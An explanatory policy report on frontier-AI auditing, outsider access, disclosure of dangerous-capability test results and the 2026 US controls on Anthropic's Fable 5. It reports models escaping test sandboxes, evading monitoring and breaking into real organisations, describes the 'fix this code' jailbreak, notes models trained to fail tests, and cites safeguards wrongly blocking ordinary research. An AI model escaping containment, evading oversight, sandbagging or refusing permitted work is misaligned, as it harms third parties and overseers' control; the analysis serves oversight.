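Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, their representatives met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for keeping their models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

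These deadlines had not yet passed in early December, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because auditors normally check a company against a standard, but these auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards have to exist. The companies will apparently write those standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its own weak standards.

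*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors as well. Without them, careful firms could lose work to firms that do a worse job. The commentary is by a professional auditor with a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Illinois' SB 315 already requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. An annual audit is better suited to checking documents and procedures than to checking a model that changes every few weeks, so it would work best alongside embedded evaluators, who can follow up on problems as they appear.

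### Should outsiders get the same access as employees?

*Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers outside AI companies should be able to use the same models as the companies' staff. It lists five ways outsiders can end up with less access. A company may never release its best model, or may release it months after its staff start using it. It may also add safeguards that don't apply to employees, charge more than outsiders can pay, or not let outsiders use techniques such as fine-tuning.

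The argument depends on AI speeding up research. If the best internal model makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and a model from three months earlier makes them twice as productive, outsiders are at a small disadvantage. But in the forecast the essay uses, progress accelerates so much that by early 2029 the same three-month delay leaves outsiders nine times as productive and insiders 84 times as productive. Outsiders could then do little to check or improve on the companies' safety work. The forecast is very speculative, and the essay concedes that its figures, which are based on software research, probably overstate the gap for other kinds of work.

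The essay's main concern was that companies would stop releasing their best models, but the public could use Fable 5.2 by November, which weakens that part of its case. Safeguards caused more trouble, though the essay expected them to matter less. One researcher replied that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for their work on controlling AI systems, and Fable blocked another researcher's ordinary strategy research. The verification programmes for cybersecurity don't necessarily help these researchers, since a request about AI research can trigger different blocks.

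The access outsiders need also depends on whether they want to use a model or study it. A researcher who wants help writing code needs a strong model with few wrongful refusals. One investigating whether the model deceives people may need to fine-tune it and inspect its internals. The case for parity seems strongest for evaluators whose findings influence whether a company releases a model, because the company could otherwise know about a danger that its evaluators had no means of finding. The case is weaker for the forecasters and grantmakers the essay also includes, since most could do their work with a public model.

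Companies object that each outsider is a security risk. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. A tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Intruders have reportedly already broken into Mythos Preview, partly through a contractor.

But employees already create the same risk of leaks. If 1,000 employees can use an unreleased model and 200 equally trustworthy outsiders join them, the expected number of leaks rises by a fifth. Six evaluators would add less than 1%. Embedding evaluators in the company can be safer than letting them work remotely, because they use the company's devices and don't need a login that works over the internet. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior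 US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, whereas an AI company's employees may be able to move straight to a rival.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to work out which security measures each kind of access needs. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, although the report says it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views.

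The core of the framework is a matrix. The rows are types of access, such as querying a model, reading its internals or changing them. The columns are security risks, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. In each cell, the taskforce rates how much that type of access contributes to that risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

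Querying the model is rated a high risk for helping people bypass safeguards but only a medium risk for theft. Read access to the model's internals is rated a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Write access is the most dangerous overall, because someone who can change a model can remove its safeguards or plant a hidden weakness that affects every later user. Hurel and colleagues emphasise that every type of access carries some risk.

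They then match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual measures, and say whether the developer alone or both sides should be responsible. To prevent theft, for instance, the developer can let testers work on the weights inside a secure environment that blocks exports, while both sides review logs of the testers' work. To prevent testers from keeping access longer than they should, the developer can make credentials expire automatically.

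A developer that follows this approach has fewer excuses for refusing access altogether, because it can address the specific risk instead. But the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They also chose not to define how much access is sufficient, so a company can use the framework to work out how to give a tester access safely, but not to judge whether it has given enough. The framework does not cover open models or tests by government regulators.

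### Cyber tests that reached real organisations

The taskforce focused on what people might do with access, deliberately or by mistake, and gave less attention to what a model might do during a test. Within months, several incidents showed why a model's behavior during testing matters.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated test environment, evaded the company's monitoring and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which misconfigured test environments had let its models reach the internet during cybersecurity tests and gain unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In August, news outlets reported that a misconfigured test at Meta had let a model compromise another company's systems.

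Anthropic initially failed to notice its incidents. OpenAI had to slow its model development for a time, and said the Hugging Face attack had led to great cost and delays in its research. Both companies have large security teams and know their models better than outside testers do. A small non-profit running similar tests could easily make the same mistakes, particularly with a version whose safeguards the developer has removed so that it will attempt an attack.

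Test access therefore needs its own containment, beyond the measures that stop people from stealing the model. Before a cyber test begins, someone who didn't build the test environment should check that the model can't reach the internet. Testers can use mock companies as targets, which makes the test less realistic but avoids giving the model a real organisation to attack. Someone with the power to stop the test should watch it as it runs, and the tester and developer should agree in advance on who will warn an affected organisation. If a tester can't meet these conditions, the developer could run the test on its own servers under the tester's direction, although the July incident shows that this doesn't guarantee containment either.

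### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Embedded evaluators have contracts that permit their work. Many other researchers test models without being invited, and they may have to break a company's terms of service to show that its safeguards fail. The company could ban them or threaten to sue, so some researchers will presumably avoid the most important tests.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Both promises are necessary, since a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit but has lost their account still can't do the work.

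Hurel and colleagues include safe harbour for good-faith research among the terms that developers and testers could put in their contracts. They pair it with a duty to report any dual-use capability to the developer within a set number of hours. A contract would protect only the testers a company has already let in, who need protection least. A public promise covering anyone who follows the rules would be more useful because it would also protect researchers the company would rather not invite.

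The main difficulty is deciding who acted in good faith, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher after getting caught. A company could ask people to register a test beforehand, or require them to stop once they have shown that a weakness exists. Evidence that someone reported the weakness quickly and privately would also help to distinguish a researcher from an attacker. Even then, a company can only give up its own legal claims. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another organisation from suing if the test damages that organisation's systems, so full protection for researchers would require a change in the law.

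## Who should see the results of dangerous-capability tests?

After every dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer has to decide whom to tell about the results, just as a researcher does after finding a security weakness. Hospitals and power companies want to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Other people want to check whether a model is as safe, or as dangerous, as somebody claims. Some of the material that would help both groups would also help an attacker. But the parts of a test result differ greatly in how useful and how dangerous they are, so a developer can publish some and show others only to people it trusts.

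### Six layers of a result

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help a novice fix a failed virology experiment. The table divides the result into six layers.

| Layer | What an honest reader gains | What a misuser could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, such as "the model can help novices significantly" | A warning to prepare | A reason to try this model |
| Score | A way to compare models and follow progress | A rough idea of which model is best |
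| Method, such as the number of questions and how testers graded them | Grounds for trusting or doubting the score | Usually little, unless it describes a planned attack in detail |
| Test questions | Evidence of whether the test measures a relevant skill | A list of problems to solve, and solutions if the answers come with it |
| Transcripts | Evidence of whether the model succeeded, failed or refused | Instructions to follow |
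| Technique that drew out the capability, such as special prompts, tools or fine-tuning | Evidence of whether the testers tried hard enough | A way to get the same help |

The danger of sharing test results also depends on what the testers found. A transcript in which the model gives useless advice is fairly harmless, and a technique that drew out nothing dangerous is hardly worth copying.

Conclusions and scores are the safest parts of an evaluation to publish, but they can mislead readers who know little about the method. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level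 with them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The other example is a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, when each question asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer. On this harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format but didn't warn readers that it could affect the comparison, even though such a warning would not have helped anyone make a virus.

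### Information hazards and spoiled tests

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Publishing a transcript that contains a working exploit is an obvious example. Developers also worry about attention hazards, where a report draws an attacker's attention to a promising technique, even if the technique is not new.

Publishing test questions creates a different problem, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes the questions and answers, a later model may repeat the answers from its training data instead of working them out.

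Suppose a test has 100 questions, and its designers treat any score below 60 as good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A model that can solve half the questions scores about 50. If it has memorised the answers to 30 questions and solves about half of the other 70, it scores about 65. The model now looks dangerous although its skill hasn't changed. A developer that knew the questions could also train a dangerous model to fail them, which would make it look safe.

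Evaluators therefore often use gated test sets, which only approved people can see. The evaluator can run the test itself and publish only the score, or share the questions with developers that agree to keep them secret and out of their training data. But to test a closed model from outside, the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so it still relies on the developer not to keep them. The evaluator can check for leaks by writing new questions of equal difficulty. If a model does much better on the old ones, it was probably trained on them.

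Gating also makes it harder for readers to judge whether a test is any good. Publishing one or two typical questions and dropping them from the score would help readers without spoiling the rest of the test.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of what developers should report about their chemical and biological benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

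- Threat relevance: what the test measures, which kind of attacker and misuse it concerns, which scores would be reassuring or worrying, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, and how people or another model graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques testers used to get its best performance.
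- Performance: typical scores, the uncertainty in them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the test, or another comparison and the reason for using it.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, what the developer expects from its next models, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

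Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a stricter requirement for full credit. For a sample question, the developer must provide at least one question with an answer. For full credit, it must also state whether the question is typical of the test. For score thresholds, the developer must at least say whether the test can provide strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must give the score ranges and say whether it set them before running the test, because a developer that sees the score first can choose a threshold just above it.

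Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. They can also black out parts of a question. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen, hiding the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps but giving the approximate length of the hidden passages. A reader can see how complicated the task is without learning how to do it.

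STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for carefully describing a bad test. Its first version also doesn't cover trials with human participants or open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but each report met far fewer on any single test. Counting partial credit, each report's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and only five of 19 for Gemini. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

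The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show that they ignored it. The scores also don't show how good reporting was in late 2026. But at least one gap may have persisted, since thezvi similarly complained that Anthropic didn't say what score would have put the 5.2 model over its threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 included the model's results on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult task. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear revealing dangerous information or spoiling the test, but argue that sharing a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out carries little risk of either.

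Anthropic withheld far more about nuclear weapons. It has its models evaluated in partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration but published none of the results. The agency gave Anthropic itself only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. This secrecy is easier to defend because the agency knows much more about nuclear weapons than any AI company and doesn't profit from sales of the model.

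A newer proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), combines reporting guidelines with data about test runs and benchmarks, and presents the information differently to different types of reader. This could help a hospital manager who has no use for a list of grading rules. But it doesn't settle which readers should see the dangerous parts.

### Sharing results with a trusted group

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has proposed tiers for the results of biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends three:

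- Public: the research question, an outline of the method, the models tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers: complete descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and interpretation, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model.
- Private: specific weaknesses that people could exploit, training data and private test sets.

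The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their techniques for enhancing a model. Many wanted this so that others could repeat the test, but too few agreed to put the techniques in the public tier. STREAM recommends reporting them in more detail.

The Forum also says the right tier can depend on the result. Some of its experts argue that a developer should reveal more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, but may keep most of the details private when it finds one. This makes sense for each result, but it makes claims of danger the hardest to check. And if developers always publish the details of reassuring tests, an attacker can infer from missing details that a test may have found a dangerous ability.

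In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or evaluations. A company could therefore warn a rival about a dangerous capability without permitting it to use the warning to build a better product.

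By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared collections of jailbreaks and used their information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets about dual-use prompts, according to the Forum's update *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe them. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The pilot also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, although the Forum plans to invite other frontier companies.

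### Publishing after a delay

Secrecy can be temporary. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to its maintainers, wait for a fix, and then publish the details. The Forum suggests handling model weaknesses similarly, disclosing them more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a set period, such as 12 months.

Publishing details after a fixed deadline works well for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can block it and the details then help other developers check their own models. It works badly for an open-weight model, whose users may never install the fix, and for a transcript that explains how to make a weapon, because the instructions remain just as useful after the model is updated. A fixed deadline is therefore sensible for techniques that developers can block, but not for information that stays dangerous after a fix.

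### What the law requires developers to disclose

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to give the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, a full report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results and explain how testers elicited and scored the model's answers. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from picking only the samples that make it look good. Companies may redact the report only where national security laws require it.

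The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they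 must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This stops a company from leaving things out without saying so, but a summary can satisfy the law without including enough of the method for anyone to check a score.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication rules. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An alarming test score is not necessarily an incident, so the state may not learn of it even with the shorter deadline. The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules under which voluntarily sharing a finding triggers a duty to report it, because companies would then share less. The concern is plausible, though the companies that write the Forum's advice would be subject to such rules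 and so have an interest in avoiding them.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the most secrecy. It tells US agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to decide the capability level at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency applies the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

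Classified tests can use real attack methods, and their questions are unlikely to end up in training data. But a developer may learn that its model is over the threshold without learning why, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency treats competing companies alike. The government could help outsiders judge this by publishing which models it has tested and when, and by describing the threshold in general terms.

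### Who receives what

The table shows what each audience could usually expect in early December 2026. "By agreement" means access depends on a private arrangement. The row for the AI Office lists what signatories of the code have promised. The row for US security agencies covers the classified tests that the agencies design themselves under the order.

| Audience | Conclusion | Scores | Method | Questions | Transcripts | Technique |
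|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Many | Outline | Those of public tests, few others | Rarely | Outline |
| Customers | Yes | Many | Outline | As the public | Rarely | Outline |
| Vetted researchers | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | Their own; others by agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Other developers | Yes | Many | Outline; more if shared through the Forum | Some, if shared | If shared | If shared |
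| EU AI Office | Yes | All relevant ones | Yes | Description and samples | Samples, more on request | Yes |
| California | Summary | Summary | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| US security agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Customers that want to use a model to defend themselves, such as hospitals, generally get the same system card as everyone else, although they may need to know which of their systems the model could attack. A developer could share more detail with verified defenders, just as it gives them looser safeguards. A hospital would probably benefit more from a list of urgent protective steps than from a test transcript.

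### The evidence against Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed about how dangerous Claude Fable 5 was, but hardly anyone else could see the evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards within days of its release on 9 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about an unrelated topic. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. The government issued its directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

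Amazon and Anthropic could share jailbreaks under the Forum's agreement, but in May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. The finding therefore reached senior officials partly by chance, though they may have been looking for it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

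The government offered the public very little evidence. Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a highly credible partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the method, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations.

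In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive, and concluded that the report's method had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

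Anthropic also showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the most detailed independent description of the experiment. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the fixes.

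Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same kind of output, because a script that checks a fix often has to try the attack that the fix should stop. The government could reasonably worry about such a script even if a defender had good reason to want it.

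It matters more whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they didn't already have. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the report exposed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but provided almost no evidence of added danger.

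Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in that finding. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts reached a similar view in an open letter. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the letter adds little evidence about the experiment. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but that judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't establish how dangerous this gap was.

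On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better case about the Amazon report. It named the models it had compared, and an outside expert described the experiment in enough detail for others to try something similar. Sacks offered no comparable detail. When the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Outsiders could not tell from this statement whether officials had changed their minds about the danger or were satisfied with Anthropic's new classifier, which the company says blocks the method in over 99% of cases.

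### Did the evidence need to stay secret?

While Fable 5 was publicly available, there was a good argument for keeping the method secret, because publishing it would have shown attackers how to get past the safeguards. That argument weakened once Anthropic took the model offline. Publication could still have helped people attack similar models, but it would have helped little if those models could already find the flaws without a jailbreak. By mid-June, Moussouris had published the central prompt anyway.

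Intelligence about a Chinese-linked group would have been a better reason for secrecy, because revealing it might have exposed how the government learned of the group. Officials could still have shown it to Anthropic staff with security clearance or to the congressional committees that oversee the intelligence agencies. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that such restrictions need a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules.

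Amazon or the government could have published enough for the public to judge the dispute without releasing the dangerous details. They could have given the number of tasks, the models compared, how often each model succeeded and how much human help it needed, and left out the prompts, the exploit code and the names of any unfixed flaws. An outside laboratory with access to the full report could then have repeated the comparison and confirmed or corrected the figures.

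Anthropic has since proposed a scale for describing jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score fairly low on the third because of the manual steps, and high on the fourth because "fix this code" is an obvious prompt. A government that disagreed could name the score it disputed without publishing the prompts.

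Claims of safety are harder to check than claims of danger, because failed attempts to make a model do harm are weaker evidence than a repeatable demonstration that it can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests can't yet rule out a particular harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is normally a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems. Anthropic's claim that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore useful evidence of effort, but it can't show that none exists.

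Readers judging a safety claim mainly need to know how hard the testers tried, which techniques they used and which safeguards were turned off. These details are often safer to publish than a successful attack, because the techniques didn't work. A developer that claims its model is safe therefore has less excuse for keeping its methods secret than one that has found a dangerous ability.

Some evidence will remain too dangerous to publish, so outsiders will have to rely on someone who has seen it. STREAM's provision for third parties is sensible, but much depends on who chooses them. Moussouris appears to have been careful and well qualified, but Anthropic picked her and decided what to send her. An independent body would be more convincing if it could ask for any relevant record, state what it had not seen, and publish its disagreement with either side. The government would have to accept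 the same reviews of its own claims, because an agency that restricts a model on secret evidence can be wrong in the same ways as a company that releases one.

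## How far should governments choose the users?

A government worried about a model can block its release, or allow it and choose the customers. Choosing customers gives officials finer control, because they can keep the model from likely attackers without denying it to hospitals. It also gives them a say in which companies benefit from the strongest AI. The US government used both approaches in June 2026, within weeks of President Trump setting up a voluntary review process.

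### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register, sets out a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, using the classified tests and threshold that the agencies develop. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, trusted partners get the model before everyone else, and the developer and the government select those partners together.

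The order's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, the partners might wait until 31 March and the public for several more weeks.

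The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies find these defenders hard to serve through their own programmes.

Developers can refuse to take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But an article in Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing law or a new one from Congress. The clause also applies only to its own section of the order, so officials could still use other powers Congress had given them, such as export controls.

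The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that the agencies may become targets for hackers once they hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

### From the June directive to the release of GPT-5.6

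On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government turned to export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone, including American customers.

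Officials gave two reasons for acting. The first was the jailbreak that Amazon had reported, which Anthropic could address by improving its safeguards. The second was that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which an official told Axios might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Anthropic could do little to speed up that work, so the second reason left it without a clear way to get the directive lifted.

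On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to about 100 approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls stayed in place for everyone else and that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, thus came back before the safer Fable 5, which makes sense if officials trusted their choice of users more than Fable's safeguards.

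OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, to about 20 customers. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI announced that the government had requested the limited preview and that it had told officials about its partners' participation. Chief executive Sam Altman described much more government control in a memo to staff, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

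The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

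OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The day before, Axios had reported that the administration had given it the "green light", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI accepted the government's request and limited its release for 13 days. Anthropic had refused a request to pause, according to the official who spoke to Axios, and lost its two best models for 18 days. Other developers could easily conclude that refusing a voluntary request is worse for them than accepting it.

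### Is using a hosted model an "export"?

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

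Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the Commerce Department cited. One applies to military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits badly with a ban that also covered Canadians and Germans, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but the government still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

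Whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export depends on what is supposedly being exported. The model's weights are the easiest case. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights probably counts. But customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so this argument applies only to some of Anthropic's employees, not to its ordinary users.

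A second possibility is that the answers are exports. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, but a translated document would not. To justify a total ban on this basis, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate these two kinds of answers. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

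The government's broadest claim would be that using the model is itself an export. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, because the technology has not been revealed. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

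The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could train a copy of a model on its answers, which is called distillation. But *Harvard Law Review* compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable code from it. Distillation also requires a very large number of answers, so it could justify controls on unusually heavy users much more easily than a ban on a tourist asking one question.

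Rozenshtein considered the directive's authority plausible on its face, but he was writing before the letter became public, and the provisions cited in the letter make the government's case look weaker. *Harvard Law Review* calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The government could probably restrict who handles the weights, but banning all foreign use of a hosted model is much harder to reconcile with its earlier rules.

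Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. As of early December there was no sign of a ruling, and a court might decide there is nothing left to rule on because the controls have ended. That would leave other developers unsure whether the department could impose similar controls on them.

### Who decided on access after July?

On 17 July, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions, according to the report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

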